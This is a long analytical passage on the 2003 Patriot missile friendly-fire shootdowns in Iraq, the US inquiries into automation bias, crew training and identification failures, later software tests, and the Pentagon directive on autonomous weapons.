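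A ballistic missile does not dodge, so a target that began to take evasive action was almost certainly an aircraft. But the crews could have noticed this only in the last seconds of the engagement, and only if the display was following White's jet rather than a false track.

Whether amplifying the track would have helped depends on the same question. The data would have shown the operators whether the system had recorded a missile's speed or an aircraft's. Checking it could have saved White if the system had measured the F/A-18's real speed and put the wrong symbol on it, but if the system had calculated a missile's speed from false echoes, the data would have supported the misidentification. Alpha Battery's officers checked the data and did not fire, which suggests that the procedure could work when there was time for it. Riggs's sources said that Echo's missiles were launching before anyone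 could check.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair. He believed the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had followed their Army training, in units whose commanders also believed the system was reliable. In its letter, the Navy also blamed an "institutional failure, through training and doctrine" to prepare Patriot units to fight alongside the other services, which partly supports Hawley's view.

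The instruction to amplify existed, and the tactical director apparently did not follow it. But his order led to White's death only because the batteries were in automatic mode with an eligible target, and he did not mean it as an order to fire. Punishing him would have left the next officer able to make the same mistake. White's father, a former combat pilot in Vietnam, did not hold the soldiers responsible. He blamed the Army for not warning the other services about what its displays were showing.

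The Navy's letter also raised the possibility that White had not switched on his IFF transponder. Raytheon's lawyers likewise wrote that he "may not have" done so. An inactive transponder would help explain why no reply stopped the launch, but not why there was a false track. If the system was sending its IFF query towards a false target 15 km from the aircraft, it might not have matched a reply to the missile track even with the transponder on.

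No court decided between these accounts. Raytheon argued that the Army had known of Patriot's limits, accepted them, and concluded that its operators could have prevented the accident by following procedures. To prove this, the company needed documents on Patriot's software and the rules of engagement, which the Secretary of the Army declared state secrets. Judge Stearns accepted that White's family could make an initial case from public information. But he found that Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without the secret material, so he dismissed the suit in December 2008.

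### The Air Force withdraws permission to fire

The day after White died, Echo Battery's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, according to Riggs's sources. The battery had lost contact with its command post and had the authority to fire on its own. Its officers did not trust the system and held fire. They later came to believe the tracks had been friendly aircraft. If the sources are right, the new restrictions on Patriot had not yet reached every battery.

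The Air Force then barred Patriot units from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Trench Art reports that commanders also forbade crews to leave launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to rely on unencrypted IFF, which had proved more dependable. Unencrypted IFF could protect an aircraft only from batteries that had loaded the codes for it, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded them.

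The new rule covered both errors that had killed airmen. A crew that saw an anti-radiation missile could no longer fire on its own judgement, and a false ballistic missile track could no longer trigger a launch when someone moved the launchers to ready. The rule also brought in people who could see the radar aircraft's air picture.

But having to ask the Air Force before launching made Patriot nearly useless for its main task of stopping ballistic missiles. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers 100 km in about 100 seconds. If the Patriot interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, the crew has 75 seconds to detect the missile, ask the Air Force, receive an answer and launch. Hawley considers this impractical for many ballistic missiles and writes that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight".

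The restriction did not harm the coalition in 2003, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The batteries did not launch again during the invasion. By Hawley's count, they had carried out 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. When he published his account in 2017, the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

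## What the US investigations found, 2003 to 2007

Lieutenant General Kadish, who ran the US missile defence programmes, told a hearing in April 2003 that he thought both human and mechanical error might have caused the Patriot incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times, and he urged people to wait for the investigations. By October the Army's boards of inquiry, the Army Inspector General, the Air Force and US Central Command had all begun investigating. Most of what they wrote is classified, and the public knows it mainly through two further inquiries, by the Defense Science Board and the Army Research Laboratory.

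### The Defense Science Board task force

Michael Wynne, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, commissioned the Defense Science Board's study in June 2003, according to SpaceNews. Michael Williams, a retired Marine Corps general, and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, led the task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004. It had to identify the lessons of Patriot's overall performance in Iraq, including the friendly-fire losses, and judge whether the Army could build those lessons into Patriot and its planned successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System.

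The task force heard about 40 briefings at seven meetings. The Army office that develops Patriot gave many of them, and the manufacturers Raytheon and Lockheed Martin also presented. The Defense Science Board's published list of briefings includes none from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, or from the Army's test command. The closest thing to a test briefing came from the Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team, which ran exercises to study how forces tell friend from enemy. The members may have read test reports without a briefing, but the list suggests that testing was not their main interest.

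The task force judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It counted eight of the nine engagements as successful, based on observations from other sensors, and considered the ninth a probable success. None of the nine incoming missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed all nine as successes without that reservation.

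The perfect score covers only the ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and it leaves out false alarms. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, the Army's headquarters for air defence in the war, counted at least 23 Iraqi ballistic and cruise missiles, according to Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Patriot did not engage 14 of them. Four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The command gave no official explanation for the remaining nine, although it implied that at least three were not heading for anything important. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles.

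### The three shortfalls

The task force warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the friendly-fire incidents had happened. It described three shortfalls without dividing the blame.

One problem was Mode 4 IFF, which had performed poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The members were "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. Coyle, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, suggested that the Pentagon treated IFF as a less important purchase than large, visible weapons.

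The task force wanted Mode 4 repaired. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, which could protect a pilot whose transponder had failed. But the Tornado was already following the published speeds and heights for its return when Patriot shot it down. A corridor would have saved the aircraft only if the battery had known about it and the software or the crew had given the corridor more weight than the missile classification.

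The next shortfall was the lack of a shared picture of the sky. The task force found that the US military was "a long way" from having Patriot, radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchange data and agree on which tracks were the same object, although people tended to assume they already did. Some of the obstacles may have been rules rather than equipment. Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that studies operations for the US Navy, briefed the members on a ban on moving data in and out of the war zone and on Pentagon regulations that limited the matching of tracks.

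CNA (2018) later described the F/A-18 shootdown, drawing on a study by Lewis. A radar aircraft tracked both F/A-18s and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but as unknown aircraft, and its tracks were never matched with the radar aircraft's. According to CNA, the operator had not been monitoring the available information, which included the friendly identification. In its letter of August 2003, the Navy instead blamed the missing connection between the batteries and the radar aircraft. A data link would remedy the failure the Navy described, but if CNA is right, some of the information was already available to the operator, and a new link would not have helped without better displays or training.

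The third shortfall was that Patriot operated largely automatically. This made sense against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were only a few missiles and tens of thousands of friendly sorties. The task force recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

Considering each track takes time that crews may not have. The 32nd Command reported that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket. Even if detection were instant, an operator who spent ten seconds considering each track could get through at most nine in that time. The task force expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with missiles and aircraft attacking at once. Crews would need more automation to handle more missiles, but also more human judgement because aircraft would be mixed in with them.

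A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the study had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. This is compatible with the task force's criticism, since a system can work as designed and still suit a particular war badly. Coyle thought that operators could have a larger part in the decision without slowing it much, and that commanders should tell batteries which aircraft to expect overhead. Baker Spring, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives, and he did not want the losses to lead to changes that slowed future operations.

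### What the task force wrote about tests

The three pages of public findings do not criticize Patriot's operational tests. The task force wrote that training exercises had exposed the weakness of IFF, but did not say that test scenarios had left out air traffic as heavy as Iraq's or the many radars, radios and jammers operating there. The classified report may discuss this.

The claim that the tests left out these conditions is therefore an inference. The inference is strong for the 1996 test, because the planners planned for about one aircraft an hour and three Patriot radars. It is weaker for the 2002 test because the Army has not published the simulator's scenarios, although a single simulated battery could not have reproduced interference between real radars.

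The 32nd Command came closest to an official statement about transmitters. It described the battlefield as "cluttered cyberspace", in which signals from different equipment interfered with one another and confused radars and communications. It thought this could have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, and it recommended an analysis of electromagnetic interference and new tactics that would also work in Korea. These recommendations suggest that the Army had not already tested Patriot thoroughly under such conditions, though the Arms Control Association's account of the command's report does not mention any earlier tests.

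### The Army Board of Inquiry on training

The Army Board of Inquiry's reports on the shootdowns are classified, but staff at the Army Research Laboratory read them and published some short quotations. The board criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology". It found that training emphasised "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". It considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and it told the Army to reassess how much expertise the system required.

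*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams for Air* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) criticizes the drills the Army used to teach crews to fight an air battle, which were much like those for packing up and moving a battery. Moving a battery involves a fixed series of steps, so repetition works well. In an air battle, the next step depends on what the crew thinks is happening, and a drill covers only a narrow and predictable range of situations.

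Other Army documents support the board. In a September 2003 information paper on the war's problems, the air defence school's staff wrote that units concentrated on qualifying at "Table VIII", which limited their ability to carry out their missions. The tables are stages of crew certification. Hawley and Mares describe one battalion's programme of 12 tables, in which Table VIII is the last of the intermediate ones. A unit that trained mainly for Table VIII would therefore have neglected the advanced stages. The staff also wrote that soldiers knew very little about the data they loaded into Patriot before a battle, or about how those data affected the fighting.

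In December 2004, the U.S. Army announced that Patriot operators "receive extensive training in a highly realistic, joint service environment". The Army may have improved the training after the war, but Hawley and Mares saw serious faults in one Patriot unit's training in 2005 and 2006.

The published quotations give a lopsided view of the board's work because the laboratory was studying human performance and quoted the passages about people. Hawley and Mares write that the boards also did "an excellent job" of describing the technical circumstances. Those descriptions might explain the false ballistic missile track, but the Army has not released them.

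### The Patriot Vigilance study

Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, read the boards' conclusions and became convinced that human performance was part of the problem. He saw a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and an "absolute trust in automation". In the spring of 2004 he asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, and the project became known as Patriot Vigilance.

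Hawley and his team spent the summer and early autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate. They briefed Vane in October. Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable". He did not want another reconstruction of the operators' actions, because the boards had already produced one. The team therefore treated the losses as a case study and traced them back to earlier decisions about design, training and staffing. It did not run experiments or measure how often crews caught the software's mistakes.

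Vane's request was prompted by what the laboratory calls an unacceptable rate of friendly fire. US Patriot units had carried out 11 engagements, and two of them were against friendly aircraft:

2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18 per cent

This means that 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes, not that Patriot fired on 18 per cent of the friendly aircraft it detected. The coalition lost about one aircraft this way for every 20,000 sorties. The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired ten times as many and Patriot had engaged 90 of them, the same two shootdowns would have been 2 per cent of engagements (2 ÷ 92).

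Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure was a good reason for Vane to order a study, but it is a poor measure of how often the software misclassified aircraft, because it omits every friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified without firing, including the second F/A-18 on 2 April.

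### How the laboratory explained the losses

Hawley's explanation begins with what he calls "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate what a machine can do and leave the rest to people, without asking whether the remaining tasks make a workable job. In Patriot's automatic mode, the operator's job was to watch the engagement and stop it if the software was wrong. Neither the designers nor the testers had paid much attention to what this job involved, whether a person could do it, how to train for it, or how reliable the crew and machine would be together.

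In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco review research on why monitoring an automated system is hard. Even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. People who seldom intervene lose their feel for the system, so they notice trouble later and take longer to respond. Reliable automation can make this worse, because a long run of correct answers gives operators little reason to check the next one.

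The review includes a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the fifth level the computer acts if the operator approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits the fifth level and its automatic mode the sixth. If the operator is distracted, confused or unable to decide, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

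According to Hawley, two other conditions made the automation more dangerous. The system made classification errors that the Army had not taught crews to expect, and the Army had trusted the system strongly since 1991. Developers looked for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence, but the crew and software together remained too unreliable at classification and identification. Meanwhile, the Army taught crews by drill and often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions at the control station and the battalion command post.

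The result was "automation bias", which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that a highly automated system with poorly trained operators can be fully automatic in practice. An operator who always accepts the system's recommendation delays the engagement without exercising any judgement.

This account convincingly explains why nobody stopped the engagements, but it was based on the cases that went wrong. Alpha Battery's officers held their fire on 2 April, and Echo Battery's did so the next day, although they belonged to the same Army as the crews that fired and probably had similar training. Alpha had more time, and Echo had just learned not to trust its display. So the training and culture raised the risk of a wrong shot without making it certain. Measuring the increase would require comparing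 crews that fired with crews that did not, and none of the published findings include such a comparison.

The explanation also starts after the software had misclassified a track, so it does not cover why the system showed a ballistic missile where the F/A-18 was flying.

### Giving control back to the crew

The laboratory recommended that the Army reconsider what it automated and what it asked of operators, so that soldiers made the decision to fire. It also recommended developing much more expert crews. The classified Defense Science Board report gave similar advice. In the parts Hawley was able to quote, it called for a "man-in-the-loop" approach and for training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

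In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) count an operator as in control only if the decision to shoot or hold fire comes from conscious reasoning. By this definition, an operator who presses a button because the computer recommends it is not in control.

They also proposed that crews practise whole engagements under an expert who explained why each decision was good or bad. The Army assessed crews one task at a time, and a trainee could pass every task yet remain "clueless" about how to fight an air battle. The proposed training would use several scenarios for each skill so that trainees could not simply memorise one. Repeating the surprises of 2003 would not be enough, since the next war would bring different ones.

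One estimate is that a novice needs 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years full-time, to become an entry-level expert in this kind of work. Army courses had fixed lengths, and in 2011 Hawley wrote that the Army's personnel system moved people on before they became competent. A crew that has seen too many false alarms in training may also become too distrustful of the system and ignore a real missile, so trainees need to learn when the system is likely to be wrong, not just that it can be.

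After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions. It concluded that good decisions depend on understanding the situation, and that crews without deep expertise cannot gain that understanding from better equipment alone. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in the human-factors documents on Patriot.

CNA is more sceptical of human control as a remedy. It reports that friendly fire caused 17 per cent of US casualties in the major combat of 2003 (19 of 109), often because people misidentified their own side. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange markings on a column of vehicles and asked their controller whether friendly forces were nearby. The controller said there were none, and the pilots decided that the markings were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier.

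CNA recommends making some of the important judgements earlier, before anyone is under pressure. For the Tornado, this could have meant keeping the Patriot battery away from the return route or making sure the battery had its Mode 1 codes. The laboratory also wanted to change procedures and command arrangements, so the two approaches overlap. But earlier precautions can protect an aircraft even when the Patriot crew on duty is tired or inexperienced.

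### More comprehensive and rigorous tests

In his 2007 report, Hawley recommended that the Army make its operational tests "more comprehensive and rigorous", particularly in how they account for the equipment's operators. He based this on Patriot test reports going back to the 1980s and on a 2006 test of new Patriot software, which his team helped evaluate.

The Army treated soldiers' performance as a "supportability" issue, separate from the performance of the system. Testers therefore concentrated on hardware and software, which helps explain why they never checked whether crews could catch classification errors.

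The training of the test crews also matters, because otherwise a tester cannot separate the quality of the equipment from the skill of the people using it. Suppose that the old software misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 100, and that a well-trained crew misses one in five of these errors. The new software makes half as many errors, but the Army tests it with a poorly trained crew that misses two in five:

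old software: 1/100 × 1/5 = 1 wrong shot in 500

new software: 1/200 × 2/5 = 1 wrong shot in 500

The test would show no improvement, even though the software had become twice as good. If the crews were swapped, the new software would look four times as good as the old.

Hawley uses the term "hollow test", borrowed from the US Congress's audit office, for a test that meets the requirement to hold one but adds nothing to what people know about the system. When a test crew is unprepared, planners may restrict or script the events so that the test can be finished, which removes the unexpected situations in which a crew's judgement matters most. Hawley saw a great deal of this in 2006. In 1990 he and a colleague had already reviewed a sample of operational tests and found that poor preparation of the soldiers was one of the most frequent reasons for failure.

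Preparing test crews better creates a problem, because an operational test is supposed to use ordinary soldiers. If the Army trains the test crews far beyond the normal standard, it will learn how Patriot performs with expert crews, not how it will perform in war. The Army could test both kinds of crew, which would require more test time, or give every unit the same training as the test crews, which would require a much larger training budget.

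In 2011 Hawley proposed that the Army analyse and test "the manned system in its organizational context". For Patriot, this would include the crews, the battalion command post and the outside headquarters that influence a decision to fire. A test on that scale could show what happens when a battery loses its data link or when two command posts disagree about a track. It would also be expensive and harder to repeat than a test of one battery with a simulator.

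Hawley's criticism is mainly about people and organisation. He does not claim that the pre-war tests had too few aircraft or transmitters, so his call for more comprehensive tests does not officially confirm that they did.

### Where the inquiries agreed

The table shows which problems appear in each inquiry's published findings. For the Army Board of Inquiry, only the laboratory's quotations are available.

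| Problem | Defense Science Board | Army Board of Inquiry | Army Research Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much trust in automation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inadequate crew training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poor awareness of the wider air picture | Yes | Not in the quotations | Yes |
| Unreliable Mode 4 IFF | Yes | Not in the quotations | No |
| Misclassified tracks in earlier operational tests | No | Not in the quotations | Yes |
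| Inadequate operational tests | No | Not in the quotations | Yes |

The three investigations' agreement on automation and training is good evidence, but they were not fully independent. The laboratory's team had read the Board of Inquiry's documents, and the task force had heard about the Army's investigation from the office that develops Patriot. But the task force finished in June 2004, four months before the laboratory briefed Vane, so it did not simply adopt the laboratory's conclusions. The British inquiry, which had its own evidence, also criticised how the US Army trained its crews.

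Of these inquiries, only the laboratory's publicly reported that operational tests before the war had revealed misclassified tracks. None published how many friendly aircraft Patriot misclassified in Iraq, or how often a crew recognised the mistake and held fire. Investigators were still working on the technical cause of the F/A-18 loss in March 2004, 11 months after Lieutenant White's death, when a consultant to the Army's missile defence office gave the task force an "additional assessment" of the incident. That assessment remains unpublished.

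## Software changes, repeat tests and later friendly-fire losses, 2005 to 2026

In the autumn of 2005 a Patriot unit began training on a new software release, PDB-6, which the Army had developed to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. Hawley, whose team evaluated the soldiers' side of the operational test that followed, calls the software fixes "wide-ranging" but does not list them, so his account leaves open whether PDB-6 narrowed the criteria that had matched the Tornado, rejected false echoes of the kind that may have led to the loss of the F/A-18, or did both. The two repairs would be separate, so one could succeed even if the other failed.

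### Changing who fires

The Army used the same test to try a new way of deciding to fire. In 2003 the two people at the consoles of a control station had shared that decision with the officers at the battalion command post. The Army now added a Fire Coordination Center to the command post. Hawley compares it to the combat information center of a Navy Aegis cruiser, the room where a team of sailors runs the ship's air defence. If the idea worked, the new center would become the "trigger-puller" for the battalion.

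The center was meant to give the people who fire a better view of the sky, which the crews had lacked in both shootdowns. Hawley thought that before the Army adopted it, the center had to supply information that made decisions more accurate, and do so within the few seconds a crew may have to respond to a ballistic missile.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of wrong shots, but only if the people making it do not repeat the first mistake:

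share of errors that get through = share the battery crew misses × share of those that the center also misses

Suppose a battery crew misses half of the software's classification errors. If the center misses half of the errors that reach it, a quarter of all errors get through. But if the center is looking at the same misleading track, it may miss 90 per cent of the errors that reach it, and 45 per cent of all errors get through. On 2 April 2003, operators at two batteries and a command post all accepted a false missile track as real. The center would therefore help much more by bringing in outside evidence, such as a radar aircraft's track of the same object, than by adding people to look at Patriot's own display.

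In his 2017 memoir, Hawley confirms that the Army added oversight of firing decisions but does not say whether it did so through the Fire Coordination Center. He thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right.

### Changing what crews learn

The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. Instructors now teach soldiers how to query the system for data that support or contradict its classification of a track. Special instructions had required much the same check in April 2003, but the tactical director apparently skipped it. Soldiers who have practised the check are more likely to use it under pressure, but it cannot expose a false track if the underlying measurements are also wrong.

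Hawley considers these changes too small. The Army mostly added them to older courses without making the courses much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2007 he and his colleagues were preparing a report on a demonstration of new training methods. He called the demonstration a "tentative first step". It used a simulator that could represent different command posts, and the unit involved was the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which had seen the false missile tracks in Kuwait in 2003.

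### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

The Defense Science Board had asked the military to repair Mode 4 IFF. The US services have since moved to its successor, Mode 5, which has stronger encryption and a signal that is harder to jam. With Mode 5, each aircraft also sends its own identifying number, and in the fuller version it can report its position.

A reported position would be useful because it does not come from the Patriot radar. If a battery near Karbala had received one from Lieutenant White's F/A-18, the crew could have seen a friendly aircraft close to the supposed missile, even if the software had not connected the two. Mode 5 would have helped the Tornado less, because a transponder that has lost power cannot reply in any mode. For such an aircraft, narrower classification criteria and a crew prepared to wait are still the main protection.

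### The 2006 test of PDB-6

The Army tested PDB-6 in a limited user test, a smaller kind of operational test. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team watched the chosen unit prepare. The unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews did not reach the standards those events were meant to produce. Too little of the preparation dealt with fighting an air battle, and the reviews after each event did not give crews enough information about their mistakes.

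During the test, crews again engaged friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". His examples of those conditions are dropped tracks, tracks that the system matched wrongly, and lost network connections.

Poor links and unmatched tracks had also been among the problems in Iraq. But Hawley does not say that the software again misclassified a descending jet as an anti-radiation missile or reported a ballistic missile where there was none. The test showed that crews could still lose the information they needed to correct a mistake, but it is less clear whether the new software had fixed the two classification errors of 2003.

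The Army Evaluation Center, which assesses the Army's operational tests, concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. The release was meant partly to prevent friendly fire, but it made Patriot harder to operate for crews that investigators had already found poorly trained.

Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, in which the Army fields equipment and promises to fix its problems later. The request for release contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly left out the crews' difficulties. Hawley was arguing for more attention to his own specialty, so his description of the pressure is one-sided. But the Army's evaluators had reached much the same conclusion about the crews' training.

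Hawley also gives an administrative reason why software problems were more likely to be fixed than training problems. When a test exposed an equipment fault, Army rules required the programme's manager to produce a "get well" plan, which the independent evaluator monitored. For bad training, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to acknowledge the problem or propose a remedy.

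### Ten live flights

While the unit was training on PDB-6, the Army was firing Patriot missiles at targets in New Mexico. *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, the fiscal year 2005 account from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), covers five flights. The office's fiscal year 2013 account, *Patriot*, covers five more.

| Date | Target | Result |
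|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2004 | Two ballistic missiles | Both intercepted |
| 14 June 2005 | One ballistic missile | Intercepted |
| 8 September 2005 | One ballistic missile | Intercepted |
| 11 November 2005 | One short-range missile | Missed by all three interceptors |
| 17 November 2005 | One ballistic missile | Missed |
| October 2012 | One ballistic missile and one cruise missile | Both intercepted |
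| November 2012 | One cruise missile | Intercepted |
| December 2012 | One ballistic missile | Intercepted |
| April 2013 | One ballistic missile | Intercepted |
| June 2013 | One ballistic missile and one cruise missile | Both intercepted |

Patriot intercepted 11 of the 13 targets, including all seven in the later series. The flights were a fair test of whether its missiles hit what the crew meant to hit. All 13 targets represented enemy weapons, however, and DOT&E does not mention a friendly aircraft in any of the flights. If there were none, the results give no information about false alarms:

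friendly aircraft misclassified ÷ friendly aircraft presented = 0 ÷ 0

The most ambitious flight test, in October 2012, combined Patriot with an Aegis ship and THAAD, a longer-range Army system against ballistic missiles. Patriot hit a ballistic missile and a cruise missile at nearly the same time, amid debris from a target that THAAD had just destroyed. Patriot's radar failed during the test, but the operators restored it in time to fire. The test was good evidence that Patriot could exchange data with other air defence systems, which had been a weakness in Iraq. But it involved a few missiles that every major participant was prepared for, whereas the crews in Iraq had to deal with thousands of aircraft.

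Another flight test, in April 2013, bears on Postol's argument about how an interceptor sent after a false track came to hit an aircraft. The first PAC-3 destroyed its target and the second failed to launch. A backup missile then took off and, with the target gone, homed on debris from the first intercept and hit it. The test shows that a PAC-3 can hit another object nearby if its target is missing. It does not show that the seeker would turn sharply towards an aircraft, as Postol believed it had in 2003, because the debris was probably close to the target's expected path.

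In September 2005, by contrast, a second PAC-3 destroyed itself automatically after the first had made the intercept, which showed that the missile could abandon an engagement. Neither flight reproduced the situation near Karbala, where there was no incoming missile and a friendly jet was close to the supposed missile's position.

### The call for simulated friendly aircraft

Flying enough real aircraft to find rare errors is expensive, and DOT&E had asked for more simulators in 2004. In its 2005 report, DOT&E added that these simulators should contain "tactically representative types and numbers of targets - including friendly aircraft". It argued that they would also help the Army train crews, check software repairs and reduce the chance of undiscovered problems.

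A full simulation could have provided far more evidence than the 28 friendly presentations planned in 1996. A three-day simulation at Iraq's average rate of 57.5 sorties an hour would contain:

57.5 sorties an hour × 72 hours = 4,140 friendly flights

If Patriot classified all 4,140 flights correctly, and the flights were independent, the testers could rule out an error rate above about one in 1,400 (3 ÷ 4,140) with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth of the flights passed through the battalion's sector, that limit would be about one in 140. Either limit would be much lower than the one in ten that 28 presentations without an error could establish. The Army could repeat the run after each software change.

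The simulation would still have to include failed transponders. Even several simulators would not produce the false tracks that arise when radars receive one another's pulses, unless someone programmed the false echoes. Finding such tracks would require real radars transmitting near one another, as in the joint and coalition exercises that DOT&E also wanted.

### What the PDB-7 test covered

The Army's later software releases included PDB-6.5 and PDB-7. The Army held a limited user test of PDB-7 at White Sands Missile Range from May 2012 to January 2013. It ended with a regression test, a check that software changes have not broken something that worked before.

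DOT&E reported that PDB-7 performed better than PDB-6.5 against some threats and worse against others. The details are in a secret assessment of April 2013. Both the software and some of the operating procedures for PDB-7 reduced Patriot's performance against certain threats. The Army had not examined its procedures thoroughly before writing the ones for PDB-7.

The public account does not give the number of friendly aircraft in the test, the rate at which Patriot misclassified or misidentified them, or the number of false tracks. It therefore does not establish that the PDB-7 test met the standard DOT&E set in 2005. The secret assessment may contain these figures.

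DOT&E's recommendations provide some indirect evidence. DOT&E judged that the Army had satisfactorily addressed 14 of the 21 that had been open. In 2011 it had still been asking the Army to buy more simulators and upgrade them to model IFF, but neither request is among the seven that remained. The Army had probably done enough on both to satisfy DOT&E, or DOT&E had stopped asking. But even a simulator that models friendly aircraft well can be used in a test that includes very few friendly aircraft.

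In 2013, DOT&E was still asking the Army to test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises, in almost the same words as eight years earlier. It wanted the exercises to include "large numbers of different aircraft types, sensors, battle management elements, and weapons systems". This was the kind of test most likely to resemble the sky over Iraq in 2003. DOT&E also listed the lack of a "robust interoperability event" as an obstacle to evaluating PDB-7 properly. The October 2012 flight had connected Patriot to other missile defence systems, but it evidently did not fill this gap.

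Another open recommendation was to fire Patriot at a target imitating an anti-radiation missile, to validate the models and simulations. The Army had relied on simulated anti-radiation missiles in 1996 and still needed this check ten years after the Tornado's loss. Such a test would mainly show whether Patriot recognises a real attack. It could also help protect aircraft, because measuring how these missiles appear to the radar would make it easier for the Army to see which criteria it could tighten while still recognising the missiles.

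DOT&E also wanted tests in which crews waited for long periods without knowing when a target would be launched. A crew that knows roughly when to expect a target will be alert at the right time and can reasonably assume that the next missile on its display is real. The crews in Iraq watched for hours, and most of the missiles on their displays were false.

DOT&E again found that Patriot operators were not trained well enough for complex engagements, as it had in the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5. Before the PDB-7 test, the Army had transferred many of the unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. The soldiers who remained varied widely in skill, and DOT&E asked for future test units with a more representative mix.

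The next operational test, of PDB-8, was due to begin in 2015. DOT&E's 2013 account predates that test, so it can't show whether the Army finally tested a whole battalion with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft.

### When tests went off script

In January 2017, Hawley wrote that "incidents of the sort that occurred" in Iraq still happened in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not seen or trained for. These incidents came after the Army had changed its software, its training and its oversight of firing decisions.

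His statement is a serious objection to the view that the repairs solved the problem, but it is imprecise. He does not name the tests, so it is unclear whether he meant PDB-8 or only earlier releases. He also does not distinguish between misclassified aircraft, false tracks, and cases where crews lost track of a correctly classified friendly aircraft. He had already reported such incidents in the PDB-6 test, so the two accounts come from the same witness. DOT&E also found the crews poorly prepared, but it did not publicly report that they engaged friendly aircraft.

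More incidents in a test do not necessarily mean worse software, either. Suppose that the old software misclassifies one in 100 ordinary friendly aircraft and 20 in 100 that behave unusually, and that new software makes half as many errors of both kinds. Compare an old test that contains only ordinary flights with a new one in which a quarter of the flights are unusual:

old software, 200 ordinary aircraft: 200 × 0.01 = 2 errors

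new software, 150 ordinary and 50 unusual aircraft: (150 × 0.005) + (50 × 0.10) = 5.75 errors

The new test would produce nearly three times as many errors as the old one, even though the software was twice as good. To judge the repairs, testers would have to run the old and new releases through the same difficult scenarios with equally skilled crews.

Even so, the connection with unscripted events matters because planners had restricted and rewritten events in the PDB-6 test. If incidents appear mainly during unscripted events, a closely scripted test will make Patriot look safer than it is.

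### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive covers this kind of testing. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once an operator has activated it, it can select and engage targets without further human action, even if someone can override it. Patriot's automatic mode fits this definition.

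Under the 2023 text, these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must verify the hardware and software and run realistic developmental and operational tests. They need enough evidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for unexpected behaviour that a complex environment might produce, and keep the probability and consequences of failures low. Failures here include human error, problems between operators and machines, lost communications and situations that nobody anticipated.

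When the services change a weapon after its initial operational test, they must run regression tests to confirm that the safety features still work, and test further if the change gives the system new ways of operating. For Patriot, this would mean retesting how the system handles friendly aircraft after each software release, even if the programmers had only intended to improve its performance against missiles.

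The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons that defend occupied bases or vehicles against sudden or very heavy attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they do not target people. Patriot would often qualify, but exempt weapons must still be tested.

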